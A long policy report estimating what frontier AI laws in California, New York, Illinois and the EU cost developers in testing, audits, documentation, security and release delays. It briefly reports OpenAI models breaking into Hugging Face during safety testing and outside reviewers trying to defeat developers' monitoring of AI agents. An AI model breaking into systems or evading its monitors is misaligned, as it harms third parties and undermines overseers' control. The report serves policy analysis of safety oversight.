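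The bill also changed after the committee analysed it. The version of 17 July 2025 required large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2030 and to report incidents to the attorney general, who heads the justice department. On 5 September the Assembly amended the bill to send incident reports to the Office of Emergency Services instead. The final law has no audit requirement. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025), written for the Senate's last vote, describes the amended bill but repeats the committee's figures. These include justice department staff to review incident reports, but nothing for the Office of Emergency Services, which would now receive those reports. The $2 million a year is therefore out of date even as an estimate of the state's own costs.

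The floor analysis comes closest to giving a private cost in a letter from the bill's supporters. The Secure AI Project, one of the bill's sponsors, argued that the requirements were "minimal" compared with what large companies were already doing voluntarily, and that smaller companies would bear no burden. The first claim is about incremental cost, but the letter gives no figure for it, and part of the letter describes the earlier version of the bill.

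The same limit would apply to a fiscal analysis of SB 1047, the stricter California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. SB 1047 would have required developers to adopt safety protocols before training, have a means of shutting a model down, and undergo outside audits, all at their own expense. It would also have created a Board of Frontier Models to supervise developers. A count of public spending would include the cost of the board but not of the audits. Fiscal notes in Illinois, which now requires yearly audits, and in Michigan, where a 2025 bill proposed them, also inform legislators about public budgets, so they would not normally include what developers pay auditors.

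### When developers pay for the regulator

New York's RAISE Act charges large developers for the regulator's expenses. The regulator is a new office within the Department of Financial Services, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The state's spending on the regulator's staff therefore becomes a private compliance cost, on top of what developers spend on their own staff.

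The charge will depend on the office's budget and how the state divides it. Suppose the office costs $2 million a year, as California expected for its justice department, and five large developers share the bill, four with revenue of $25 billion each and one with $600 million.

| Method | Charge to the $600 million company | Charge to each $25 billion company |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | $400,000 (0.07% of revenue) | $400,000 (0.002% of revenue) |
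| Shares based on revenue | $12,000 (0.002% of revenue) | $497,000 (0.002% of revenue) |

With equal shares, the smallest of the five pays about 40 times as much relative to its revenue as the others do, though still well under a tenth of one percent. Companies with revenue of $500 million or less pay nothing under either method, so the charge doesn't burden the smallest developers.

The law also fines large developers $1,000 a day for failing to file their ownership and contact statement, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments*. Like other fines, this is not a compliance cost.

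Federal cost estimates are better suited to charges like New York's. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which estimates the cost of bills for Congress, also considers the costs that a bill imposes on private companies. For a bill on the Federal Communications Commission, CBO (2025) expected almost no net cost to the agency, because the agency could recover its expenses through fees. It counted any increase in those fees as a cost to the companies that pay them, and judged that cost to be small.

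CBO does not appear to have published an equivalent estimate for a frontier AI bill. The obvious candidate for one is the FRONTIER Act, a House bill that would place federal duties on large frontier developers, according to the legislative tracker BillTrack50. OpenAI has endorsed the bill, which would require independent audits, according to CBS News (*OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*). Eleven AI bills had cleared committee by mid-September 2026, but none had reached the House floor, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

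A CBO estimate might still give little information about individual developers. For the communications bill, CBO mainly tested whether the total private cost would exceed a threshold set by federal law, about $200 million a year in 2025. Ten developers could each spend $15 million a year and together remain below it. CBO could then report that the bill fell under the threshold without working out what a smaller developer would pay.

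### California's estimate for its privacy rules

California has estimated private costs in detail for another set of rules, which it planned under its consumer privacy law. The rules would require businesses to assess the risks of certain uses of personal data and to let people opt out of some automated decisions. Rinehart describes how economists at a Berkeley consultancy and California State University assessed the rules' economic effects.

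After speaking to people in the industry, the economists estimated that a business's first risk assessment would take 120 hours. At an hourly wage of $56.40, the simple average of the wages for office staff ($25.91), compliance officers ($42.67) and lawyers ($100.61), that comes to $6,768. They expected later years to cost 15 to 30 percent as much, or about $1,000 to $2,000. For the rules on automated decisions, they assumed 240 to 360 hours of a software developer's time, or $21,874 to $32,810 in the first year.

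The statewide total had a weakness similar to that of the EU-wide totals, because it depended on how many businesses would need a risk assessment. The privacy law covers 52,326 businesses. The first-year total would be $89 million if a quarter of them needed an assessment and $354 million if all of them did.

The wage matters more for the cost to a single company. Rinehart points out that many small businesses would have to hire outside specialists, and cites a market rate of $148 an hour for cybersecurity consultants. At that rate, the same 120 hours would cost $17,760. A small company without suitable staff could therefore pay more than two and a half times as much as a larger one for the same work, before adjusting for revenue.

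The $6,768 figure is not a suitable estimate for SB 53. In a privacy risk assessment, a business explains why it processes personal data and weighs the risks to consumers against the benefits, but it does not test for dangerous capabilities. The economists also assumed 120 hours for every business, so their figure cannot show whether the work grows with company size.

California estimated private costs for the privacy rules but not for SB 53, largely because an agency wrote the privacy rules and the legislature passed SB 53. State agencies must do an economic assessment when they propose a regulation with an impact of more than $50 million, but a bill needs only an analysis of public spending. New York could come closer to a private estimate because its agencies normally have to estimate the costs to affected companies when they propose rules. The amended RAISE Act gives the state's Department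 of Financial Services broad power to write them, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

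## What do testing, outside review, security and delay cost in practice?

Official estimates cover little of the testing, auditing and security work that frontier AI laws require or encourage. Actual prices are available for some of this work because researchers report what they spend on tests, evaluators disclose their budgets and at least one certification company publishes its fees. Nearly all of these prices come from work that wasn't done to comply with a frontier AI law, so they are more useful for estimating the rough cost of compliance than the exact amount.

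### Running the tests

The best-documented expense is the computing needed to test AI agents, systems that carry out tasks in many steps using tools such as a web browser. An agent may read and write a lot of text during a task, and the tester pays for all of it. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), an article on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, collects costs for about 15 benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). The organisers of one public ranking, the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, spent about $40,000 running nine models through nine benchmarks once each. An independent reproduction cost $46,000.

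One run is weak evidence because agents' results vary from run to run. On a customer-service benchmark, the success rate fell from 60 percent on a single attempt to 25 percent when the agent had to succeed on all eight attempts. Running the whole leaderboard eight times would cost about $320,000. The table multiplies the costs of five individual benchmarks by eight.

| Benchmark | What the agent does | One run | Eight runs |
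|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | Fixes 50 software problems | $4 to $1,600 | $32 to $12,800 |
| GAIA | Answers questions using the web and files | $8 to $2,829 | $62 to $22,600 |
| RE-Bench | Works on seven AI research problems | $140 to $840 | $1,120 to $6,720 |
| MLE-Bench | Enters 75 data-science competitions | about $5,500 | about $44,000 |
| PaperBench | Reproduces 20 research papers | about $9,500 | about $76,000 |

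A developer with one new model to test would pay much less than the leaderboard did for nine. The article gives price ranges for seven of the leaderboard's benchmarks, and the highest prices add up to $7,431 for one run of all seven, or about $59,000 for eight runs. The developer would pay less than that, because it can run its own model without paying the profit margin included in its public prices.

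The cost of testing also depends on the software that connects the model to its tools. In one comparison, costs for identical tasks varied 33-fold depending on the set-up. On a web-browsing benchmark, one agent cost $1,577 and got 40 percent of the tasks right, while another cost $171 and got 42 percent. A company that only wants a score for its marketing can choose the cheaper set-up, but one looking for dangerous abilities may have to try several, because it needs to know the most that the model can do.

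Testers can save money by running only some of a benchmark's tasks. For question-and-answer benchmarks, this can cut computing by a factor of 100 or more and still rank models in nearly the same order. For agent benchmarks the reduction is only a factor of 2 to 3.5, and there is no general method for shortening benchmarks that involve training a model.

These figures do not make up a complete testing budget. Most of the leaderboard's benchmarks measure ordinary skills such as coding, although RE-Bench, MLE-Bench and PaperBench are relevant to whether AI could speed up AI research, a risk that Anthropic covers in its risk reports. *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence* (Cottier 2025) put the cost of thoroughly evaluating AI capabilities at millions of dollars a year, partly because recent models do better when they get more computing per task. The price of reaching a given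 score then falls by a factor of 9 to 900 each year. A tester who waits a year therefore pays far less, but by then many other people can afford to use the same ability. For comparison, Epoch AI's *Funders* records a $600,000 grant in July 2026 for the research institute's computing budget, enough for about 15 single-run sweeps like the leaderboard's.

### Paying specialists and building tests

Testing can cost more in human labor than in computing. An agent's score on a difficult research problem is hard to interpret unless human specialists have tried the same problem. For RE-Bench, specialists made 71 attempts of up to eight hours each, or at most 568 hours in total. The scientists who wrote and checked a well-known set of graduate-level questions earned about $100 an hour, according to *Cost-of-Pass* (2025). At that rate, the human attempts would have cost up to $56,800, compared with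 at most $840 in computing for one AI run. But the human results remain useful for later models, so this is a one-off cost, and a developer that uses a published benchmark avoids it.

The cost of hiring specialists depends heavily on who they are. *CentaurEval* (2025), a study of people programming with AI help, paid its 45 participants about $40 each, or $1,800 in total. *LLMEval-Fair* (2025) paid 38 experts a total of $48,700 to prepare questions. *TasteVal* (2026), which tests how well AI systems plan experiments, recruited 24 people who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford, and paid each of them for four to 16 hours of background reading before they started. At $100 an hour, the reading alone would cost $9,600 to $38,400, and people with that experience probably charge more.

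Writing a new test takes longer than running one. *MBABench-2.0* (2026), a test of whether agents can build financial spreadsheets, required about 2,095 person-hours of work on its tasks, marking scheme and automated marker, more than a year of work for one person. At $100 to $300 an hour, that work would cost $210,000 to $630,000, well above the computing cost of any benchmark in the table.

Tests of hacking ability may also need expensive materials. The evaluation company EquiStamp was asked for a harder version of a popular cybersecurity benchmark, in which models would have to exploit serious, unpublished software flaws. One such flaw costs $50,000 to $100,000, its chief executive said in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), so ten would cost $500,000 to $1 million. An AI company suggested letting its model look for new flaws on the open internet instead, which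 would be cheaper but would put other people's systems at risk. OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face during safety testing the week before, so testers also need to budget for isolated computers and monitoring.

Much of this spending recurs because tests become outdated as models improve. Cisco built its own benchmark for its security models in July 2026 after finding that existing benchmarks could no longer measure the models' abilities. A developer that budgets for building only one test may have to build another within a year or two.

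### What outside reviewers charge

METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, has disclosed in its *Updates* how much labour some of its reviews take. In one review, a METR employee spent three weeks trying to defeat the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. In another, a METR employee and an employee of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent three weeks doing the same at OpenAI. At $300 an hour, three weeks of full-time work would cost about $36,000 for one person and $72,000 for two. These figures exclude any preparation, later writing and the time of the developers' own staff.

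Developers pay METR no fee, and METR has not accepted funding from AI companies, although it uses large amounts of free access to their models. It is funded instead by donors, who committed about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. In its *November 2025 progress report* (2025), METR sought about $5 million for each of three lines of work in 2026. These sums also pay for research, so dividing them by the number of reviews would not give the price of a review. They do show that developers' current spending on outside review is a poor guide to what it would cost them if they had to pay for it, as they will for the Illinois audit.

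The most detailed price estimate is in *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for voluntary and mandatory audits. The paper defines four levels of assurance, based on how much confidence an audit can justify.

| Level | What the auditors do | Length | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | Test one system from outside, read selected documents, interview key staff | Weeks to a few months | $300,000 to $600,000 |
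| 2. Moderate | Repeat some internal tests, read decision records, interview staff across the company | Several months | $1 million or more |
| 3. High | Monitor all models and major decisions, with full access | Several years | Several million dollars a year |
| 4. Very high | Check hardware and records closely enough to detect deliberate deception | Continuous | Several million dollars a year |

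Brundage and colleagues call these loose estimates with "very high uncertainty" and do not break them down. They also considered levels 3 and 4 beyond what auditors could do in January 2026, so nobody has paid for a complete audit at either level. The price for level 1 looks plausible, though. One certification company charges roughly €4,400 a day to review AI documentation. At that rate, treating a euro as a dollar, the level 1 price would cover 69 to 138 working days, or about five to nine weeks for a team of three.

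The Illinois audit does not match any of the four levels. It resembles level 2 in that it examines company-wide controls, but the auditor does not have to run new tests on the model, and such tests are a large part of the work even at level 1. An annual fee in the hundreds of thousands of dollars seems a reasonable guess for a large developer. The fee could be higher in the first years because few people do this work. Brundage and colleagues estimated that specialised non-profits and government institutes had only a few hundred full-time employees testing frontier models for safety.

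Developers may also struggle to find a suitable auditor. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) compares six kinds of firm that could check whether a developer follows its own framework. It rates the four largest accounting firms high on compliance reviews but low on AI expertise, and gives firms that evaluate AI the opposite ratings. Illinois requires auditors to have experience working with experts in frontier-model safety, so a developer may have to pay for both an accounting firm and an AI evaluator.

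Besides the auditor's fee, the developer also pays for the time of senior managers who negotiate the terms, employees who sit for interviews and lawyers who supervise what the reviewers can see. Reviewers usually charge for their time, so a company with badly organised records pays more. *Third-party compliance reviews* recommends appointing one employee to deal with the reviewers and carrying out an internal review first, which should shorten the outside review but also takes staff time.

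New audit organisations need money before they have customers. AVERI, founded by OpenAI's former policy chief Miles Brundage, had raised $7.5 million and wanted $13 million to cover 14 staff, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*. That is about $930,000 per person if the money lasts one year, or half that if it lasts two. Governments also pay for some evaluation. The UK's AI Security Institute has £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff, and the US think tank IFP has proposed a federal programme that would spend $13.7 million on monitoring AI and running evaluations. When a public body tests a model, the developer pays mostly for providing access and answering questions.

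### A published fee list

BSI, a British certification company, lists its prices for certification under the EU's high-risk rules in *Fees for Conformity Assessment* (2025). It charges €2,390 a day to assess a quality management system and €4,356 a day to assess technical documentation, data and models. The technical assessment takes at least three days. The list sets no minimum for the quality management assessment, so the following example assumes five days.

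| Charge | Basis | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Application | Up to ten sites | €6,535 |
| Quality management system | Five days at €2,390 | €11,950 |
| Documentation, data and models | Three days at €4,356 | €13,068 |
| Annual management | Cheapest option, with five hours of support | €2,720 |
| Total for a large company | | €34,273 |
| Total for a small company | 15 percent discount | €29,132 |

A complicated product that needed ten days for each assessment would raise the large company's total to €76,715. A company that wants predictable scheduling can book a dedicated review of its documentation for €10,925 a day instead of €4,356. The discounts for size are modest, at 20 percent for the smallest companies and 10 percent for medium-sized ones.

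BSI's prices give a partial check on the 2021 study of the AI Act, which budgeted €9,000 for a yearly outside audit of a quality management system. After BSI's annual management fee, that would pay for about two and a half days of an assessor's time. This might be enough for a small company with one product, but probably not for anything much larger.

A developer of general-purpose models would pay these fees only if it also sold a type of high-risk system that needs outside assessment. BSI was still waiting for official designation when it published the list in October 2025. Its day rates are still useful because they are published prices, whereas The Future Society assumed day rates for its estimate for large models.

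### Security: what the law asks and what protection could cost

Security has the widest range of possible costs, from writing a description to building a new data centre. In 2024, Nevo, Karpur and colleagues at the research institute RAND defined five security levels, based on which attackers a developer could keep away from its model weights. Level 1 should stop hobby hackers, and level 2 should stop professional criminals looking for easy targets. Level 3 adds organised cybercrime groups and disloyal employees. Level 4 should withstand the ordinary operations of leading state hackers, and level 5 the top-priority operations of the most capable states.

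None of the four laws specifies one of these levels. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes SB 53 as trusting companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it. A large developer at level 2 could therefore meet the states' security duty by accurately describing its level 2 security, which would take some staff time. The EU goes further by requiring adequate protection, but the spending needed to meet that standard could vary by model.

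Higher security levels quickly become expensive. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes that the US government and private companies build full-scale level 5 data centres, and estimates the funding needed at tens of billions of dollars. That estimate covers whole facilities, including buildings and probably computers that somebody would have needed anyway, so the extra cost of the security must be lower. Nevo suggests starting with small pilot sites that can run finished models but not train new ones.

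*The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, puts current best practice at AI companies below level 5. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) published a draft standard for that level, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, in May. They want the standard to preserve productivity, which matters because strict security slows research. Staff may have to work on isolated networks, pass background checks and ask permission to use the model weights. Suppose a developer employs 500 researchers for 1,800 hours a year each, at a full cost of $300 an hour. If security made them 5 percent slower, the lost time would be worth $13.5 million a year, before any spending on guards or equipment. The 5 percent is invented, but the example shows that an estimate based only on purchases could miss a large part of the cost.

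Nevo argues that self-interest won't lead companies to spend enough on preventing theft, because a developer suffers only part of the harm when an enemy state steals or sabotages its model, and one that spends heavily on security falls behind rivals that don't. As evidence, Nevo cites an earlier version of Google DeepMind's safety framework, in which the company planned only level 2 security for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties. If Nevo is right, a law requiring level 4 or 5 would add large costs even for the richest developers.

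### Documentation and incident reports

A developer's own writing and reporting time is harder to price than an auditor's fee because it is spread across many employees who also do other work. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) separates two costs of producing a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. One is the cost of managing the risk, and the other is the cost of documenting what the company did and why that was enough. Buhl and colleagues expect every developer to bear the documentation cost, but only those with weak risk management to face much of the cost of managing the risk. Templates and shared standards could make the documentation cheaper.

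The four laws do not require a full safety case, but the same division applies to a safety framework or a summary of a risk assessment. The nearest official figure for the cost of recording is BIS's 333 hours a year for each of 15 companies, or about $100,000 per company at $300 an hour. Another rough guide is BSI's minimum charge for checking technical documentation, which is €13,068 for three days' work. Writing the documents presumably takes longer than checking them.

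Anthropic voluntarily issued risk reports in February and August 2026, and METR published reviews of particular sections. Its reviews of the August report appeared on 20 October and 5 November. A company that wants outside comments on each report may therefore still be answering questions about one when it starts work on the next.

The laws' shortest deadline for reporting an incident is 24 hours, which a company can meet by having staff take turns answering the phone at night. A developer with paying customers usually has engineers on call for breakdowns anyway, so the additional cost is for training them to recognise a reportable event and for having a lawyer available. An incident desk staffed around the clock, which the laws don't require, would need about five full-time employees, because a year has 8,760 hours and one employee works about 1,800. At $300 an hour, it would cost $2.6 million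 a year.

### When a release has to wait

Income lost to a delayed release can easily exceed compliance costs, though it is not itself a compliance cost. Suppose a hypothetical developer with $600 million in annual revenue expects its next model to raise that by 20 percent, or $10 million a month. If half of the new revenue pays for the computing needed to serve customers, each month of delay costs the developer $5 million.

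Suppose the same developer spends 2,000 hours a year on documentation and reports, six times BIS's average for 15 companies. At $300 an hour, that costs $600,000. An outside review at the top of the range for level 1 costs another $600,000, for a total of $1.2 million.

| Length of delay | Income lost |
|---|---|
| One week | $1.2 million |
| Three weeks | $3.5 million |
| 30 days | $5 million |
| 60 days | $10 million |
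| 180 days | $30 million |

A week's delay costs as much as a year of paperwork and review, and a month's delay costs four times as much. The loss would be larger if customers moved to a competitor or if every later model also came out a month late. It would be smaller if customers kept buying the old model for longer or if the developer used the time to improve the new one. The loss is also smaller for developers with less revenue. Under the same assumptions, a month's delay would cost a developer earning $20 million a year about $167,000.

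This helps explain why outside testers get so little time. Some told Axios that they now have days instead of weeks before a release. In the example, if the finished model has to wait for a three-week review, the developer loses far more in income than it pays in fees. Marius Hobbhahn, head of the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, wants outside testing during training because a misaligned model could already do harm then. Earlier testing would also remove some of the delay, although the final version would still need checking.

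Neither the three state laws nor the EU's AI Act requires official approval before a release. The state laws do require a developer to have its transparency report ready at release, which could delay a badly prepared company, but preparing the report should take less than a month. Article 93 of the AI Act, however, allows the Commission to ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, which could keep the model off the European market after the Commission finds a problem. The voluntary US arrangement for early government access adds a delay only if the developer would otherwise have released the model sooner.

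Longer waits exist only in proposals. *Certified Safe* (2024) proposes a system, modelled mainly on the approval of aircraft designs, in which a developer would need permission before training a very large model and again before releasing it. The paper's history of US drug regulation gives an idea of how long approval might take. A 1938 law gave the Food and Drug Administration 60 days to reject an unsafe drug, and Congress extended that to 180 days in 1962. If the regulator used all of its time, the invented developer would lose $10 million per model under the 60-day limit and $30 million under the 180-day limit. A hold before training could also leave expensive chips idle.

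## How do the costs compare with training budgets?

The most detailed public estimate for developers of large models appears to be The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis*, which the non-profit published in December 2023, shortly before the final negotiations on the AI Act. It concluded that compliance would cost 1.34 percent of the investment in a model trained with 10^24 FLOP, 0.42 percent at 10^25 and 0.07 percent at 10^26, and called these costs negligible. The percentages depend heavily on what counts as the investment. Dividing the same compliance cost by the price of computing for the final training run alone raises the figure for the 10^25 model from 0.42 percent to about 15 percent.

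### The calculation line by line

The Future Society estimated the cost of internal testing, external testing, and documentation together with quality management. It drew on interviews with people at AI companies and evaluation organisations, OpenAI's published account of testing GPT-4, and compliance costs in industries such as cars and medical devices. It described the results as back-of-the-envelope estimates.

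For internal testing, it assumed a developer would need five extra staff for three months. Three would be legal and operations staff on €200,000 a year each, and two would be researchers who try to provoke dangerous behaviour from a model, on €424,906 each, the highest salary it found in an Anthropic job advertisement. Three months' pay for all five comes to about €362,500. Each tenfold increase in compute lengthens the work by a third, to four months at 10^25 FLOP and 5.33 months at 10^26.

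For external testing, an outside expert charges $3,000 a day and works ten days for each month of testing. The evaluator adds a flat €30,000 for support costs, and the developer assigns one legal or operations employee full-time and one researcher half-time. A one-month test therefore costs about €92,000, made up of €27,600 for the expert, €30,000 for support and €34,400 for staff time. A model that fails needs a second test. The assumed chance of failure is 10 percent at 10^24 FLOP and 50 percent at 10^25, which raises the expected cost to €101,162 and €137,948 respectively. At 10^26 FLOP, the test takes three months and the chance of failure is 90 percent, so the expected cost is €410,201.

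Documentation and quality management cost €360,000 at every size. About €330,000 of this is the CEPS study's highest figure for setting up a quality management system at a 100-person medical-device company.

| Training compute | Internal testing | External testing | Documents and quality management | Total | Investment | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | €362,500 | €101,162 | €360,000 | €824,000 | €61 million | 1.34% |
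| 10^25 FLOP | €483,300 | €137,948 | €360,000 | €981,000 | €234 million | 0.42% |
| GPT-4 (2.15 × 10^25) | €507,500 | €160,939 | €360,000 | €1,028,000 | €457 million | 0.22% |
| 10^26 FLOP | €644,000 | €410,201 | €360,000 | €1,414,000 | €1,993 million | 0.07% |

From the top row of the table to the bottom, the compliance cost rises by 72 percent and the investment by a factor of 33. Compliance cost falls as a percentage of investment mainly because large models are expensive, though the slow growth in compliance cost is an assumption.

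### What the estimate left out

The calculation estimates the cost of complying with Article 28b of the European Parliament's June 2023 draft, not the law as passed. The Future Society chose that draft because it was the strictest version under negotiation, and described the result as an upper bound. The result is not an upper bound for the final Act, which requires developers of systemic-risk models to report serious incidents, a duty Article 28b did not include. The estimate also has no line for cybersecurity or a public summary of copyrighted training data, both of which Article 28b required. Its figure for internal testing covers salaries but not computing.

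Other choices make the estimate too high. The Future Society included €330,000 for a quality management system, which the final Act does not require for general-purpose models. Removing it would cut the cost at 10^25 FLOP by a third, although the cost of a safety framework would offset some of that reduction. The Future Society also charged the €330,000 to every model, even though it was a one-off cost. A developer releasing its fifth model would already have the system and would pay only to keep it running.

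The Future Society was also campaigning for stricter rules, and it used the results to recommend binding requirements from 10^24 FLOP upwards. Most of its assumptions about compliance raised the estimated costs, which weakened its case. It used San Francisco salaries, which it put at two to three times the European level, and it budgeted for failed tests. But its choice of denominator helped its case, and that choice changes the percentages far more than the salaries do.

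### The whole cluster or the final run

For GPT-4, The Future Society counted the full purchase price of 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips at $12,500 each, or about €289 million. It added €124 million for other hardware, mostly networking, and €2 million for energy. It put staff costs at €41 million, half of what OpenAI spent on all its employees in 2022. For other model sizes, it scaled the hardware and energy costs in proportion to compute and kept staff costs the same.

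Heim and Koessler (2024) used a much smaller base in *Training Compute Thresholds*. They estimated that computing for the final training run costs about $7 million at 10^25 FLOP and $70 million at 10^26. The euro totals convert at about €0.92 to the dollar, the rate implied by the external testing figures.

| | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance cost in euros | €981,000 | €1,414,000 |
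| The same in dollars | $1.07 million | $1.54 million |
| Computing for the final run | $7 million | $70 million |
| Compliance as a share of the final run | 15% | 2.2% |
| Share given by The Future Society | 0.42% | 0.07% |

Fifteen percent overstates the burden, because developing a model costs more than its final training run. Heim and Koessler state that their figures exclude staff and all computing outside the main training run. They also assumed a rental price of $1.80 an hour for an Nvidia H100 chip, which they called rather optimistic. At that price, $7 million buys 10^25 FLOP only if the chips run at about 72 percent of their top speed in the usual 16-bit number format, and developers rarely get close to that.

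The 0.42 percent is too low because the chips are still useful after the training run. A developer that trains four models on one cluster buys the cluster once but tests and documents four models. Dividing each model's compliance cost by the full price of the cluster counts the hardware four times. The Future Society defended using the purchase price by arguing that capital is the main constraint, since cloud companies often lacked clusters large enough to train the biggest models and developers had to buy their own. It also argued that it could fairly ignore the chips' resale value because it had ignored the lasting value of compliance too. But chips that a company can reuse for its next model are worth much more than a test report on the last one.

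The purchase price is also a poor measure of costs for smaller developers, many of which rent computing power. The Chinese company MiniMax uses only cloud services for its research computing, and its competitor Z.ai appears to rely mainly on them, according to *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026).

### GPT-4 on five denominators

The best data for testing other denominators is for GPT-4. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimates that GPT-4's hardware cost $800 million to buy but the final training run cost only $40 million. The second figure is an amortised cost, which includes energy and the value the chips lost during training. That loss depends on how long the run took and how quickly better chips came out. Cottier and colleagues recommend using amortised costs for questions about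 the economics of training and purchase costs for questions about who can afford to enter the market.

They also estimated the cost of developing the whole model. Including experiments, failed attempts, fine-tuning and evaluation, development takes between 1.2 and 4 times as much computing as the final run. They put GPT-4's total hardware cost at $90 million. Across the four models they studied in detail, hardware made up 47 to 64 percent of the development cost, and research staff, including their equity, made up 29 to 49 percent. Based on those hardware percentages, GPT-4 would have cost roughly $140 million to $190 million to develop.

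| What the $1.12 million compliance cost is divided by | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Final run, amortised | $40 million | 2.8% |
| Hardware for the whole development, amortised | $90 million | 1.2% |
| Hardware, energy and research staff for the whole development | $140–190 million | 0.6–0.8% |
| Buying the cluster and paying staff for a year (The Future Society) | $496 million | 0.22% |
| Buying the cluster (Cottier and colleagues) | $800 million | 0.14% |

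The third row is the fairest comparison because it counts only what the developer used up to make the model, a cost that, like compliance, recurs with every model. By this measure, compliance would have taken about three times the share that The Future Society gave for GPT-4, but still less than 1 percent. The purchase price is still relevant to whether compliance would keep a new company out of the market. A company that has to raise $800 million for chips is unlikely to be stopped by another $1 million.

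### Training costs in 2025 and 2026

Estimates of what the final training run costs have risen since Heim and Koessler wrote. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) estimates that training a model at the 10^25 FLOP threshold costs tens of millions of euros. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) puts the cost of training with 10^26 FLOP at around $100 million.

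Denain and Wu published a formula that makes the assumptions easy to see. It divides the FLOP by the number of operations a chip actually performs in an hour, which gives the chip-hours, and multiplies those by the rental price. The chips in their calculation have a top speed of 9.89 × 10^14 operations a second. They assumed that developers achieve 15 to 35 percent of this in the main phase of training and pay $1.50 to $3.00 an hour. With 25 percent and $2.00, the calculation for 10^25 FLOP is:

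10^25 ÷ (9.89 × 10^14 × 0.25 × 3,600) = 11.2 million chip-hours

11.2 million × $2.00 = $22 million

For 10^25 FLOP, the cheapest combination in their ranges gives $12 million and the most expensive gives $56 million. These figures are ten times higher at 10^26 FLOP. Reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and learns from the results, uses chips less efficiently. If the chips ran at 10 percent of their top speed, 10^25 FLOP would cost $56 million even at $2.00 an hour. The state laws count reinforcement learning towards their threshold, so two developers that have both just passed 10^26 FLOP could have spent very different amounts.

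xAI's Grok 4 falls towards the lower end of this range. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks computing trends, estimates that training it took 246 million hours on H100 chips and cost $490 million. At 35 percent of the chips' top speed, that many hours would produce about 3 × 10^26 FLOP, or $160 million per 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI got the same cost whether it used rental prices or the falling value of purchased chips. That agreement supports the price but not the number of hours, which Epoch AI inferred from vague public statements by xAI.

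Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts the same institute's estimates to July 2026 and finds that the cost of the most expensive training runs has risen roughly tenfold since GPT-4, which would put the current record at about $400 million in 2023 dollars. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) reports projections of $1 billion to $3 billion per model for late 2027. A run of 10^27 FLOP would cost about $2.2 billion on the assumptions above, though newer chips should make it cheaper.

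Developers also spend more on research outside the final training run than the GPT-4 figures suggest. Denain and Wu compared the cost of released models' final training runs with their developers' total spending on research computing over about a year.

| Company | Spending on research computing | Share that went to final runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai | $216 million | 12.3% |
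| MiniMax | $141 million | 22.6% |

MiniMax's share falls to about 12 percent without its video models. The rest of the money paid for experiments, synthetic data and models that the companies never released. Companies that follow the leaders could skip many experiments and spend more of their budget on final runs, but three companies are too few to tell whether they do.

These shares imply that research computing was roughly four to ten times the final training run, compared with 1.2 to 4 times in Cottier and colleagues. The higher range includes basic research and abandoned projects, while the lower one covers work on a single model. The lower range is therefore a better comparison for the cost of a duty that arises with each model, such as a transparency report, and the higher one for the cost of a company-wide duty, such as an annual audit.

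### Compliance costs at observed prices

The compliance estimate also needs updating, because The Future Society counted only salaries. At the full cost of $300 an hour assumed earlier, and 1,800 working hours a year, five people working for four months cost $900,000 instead of about $525,000.

The next table shows estimated annual costs for three invented developers from 2028, when the Illinois audit requirement begins. Each sells in the EU and releases one new model a year, trained with just over 10^25, 10^26 and 10^27 FLOP respectively. The first is below the states' compute threshold, so only the EU rules apply to it. The other two have more than $500 million in revenue and must meet all of the states' requirements.

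| Item | Near 10^25 | Near 10^26 | Near 10^27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal testing: five staff for 4, 5.3 and 7.1 months | $0.9 million | $1.2 million | $1.6 million |
| Computing for tests | $0.1 million | $0.3 million | $1.0 million |
| Outside evaluation | $0.3 million | $0.6 million | $1.0 million |
| Documents, framework and reports: 2,000 hours | $0.6 million | $0.6 million | $0.6 million |
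| Illinois audit | none | $0.4 million | $0.4 million |
| New York charge | none | $0.4 million | $0.4 million |
| Total | $1.9 million | $3.5 million | $5.0 million |

The outside evaluation prices are the bottom and top of Brundage and colleagues' range for a limited review, and their starting price for a moderate one. The first developer's computing budget would pay for more than eight runs of the seven agent benchmarks priced earlier. The third developer's computing budget is the low end of Cottier's "millions of dollars a year". The audit fee is a guess, but it seems likely to be in the hundreds of thousands of dollars. The New York charge assumes that five companies split a $2 million budget equally.

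The totals are about twice The Future Society's at 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP, even without the cost of a quality management system. The totals also leave out security, which could cost more than everything else combined, because none of the laws sets a security standard precise enough to estimate the cost of meeting it.

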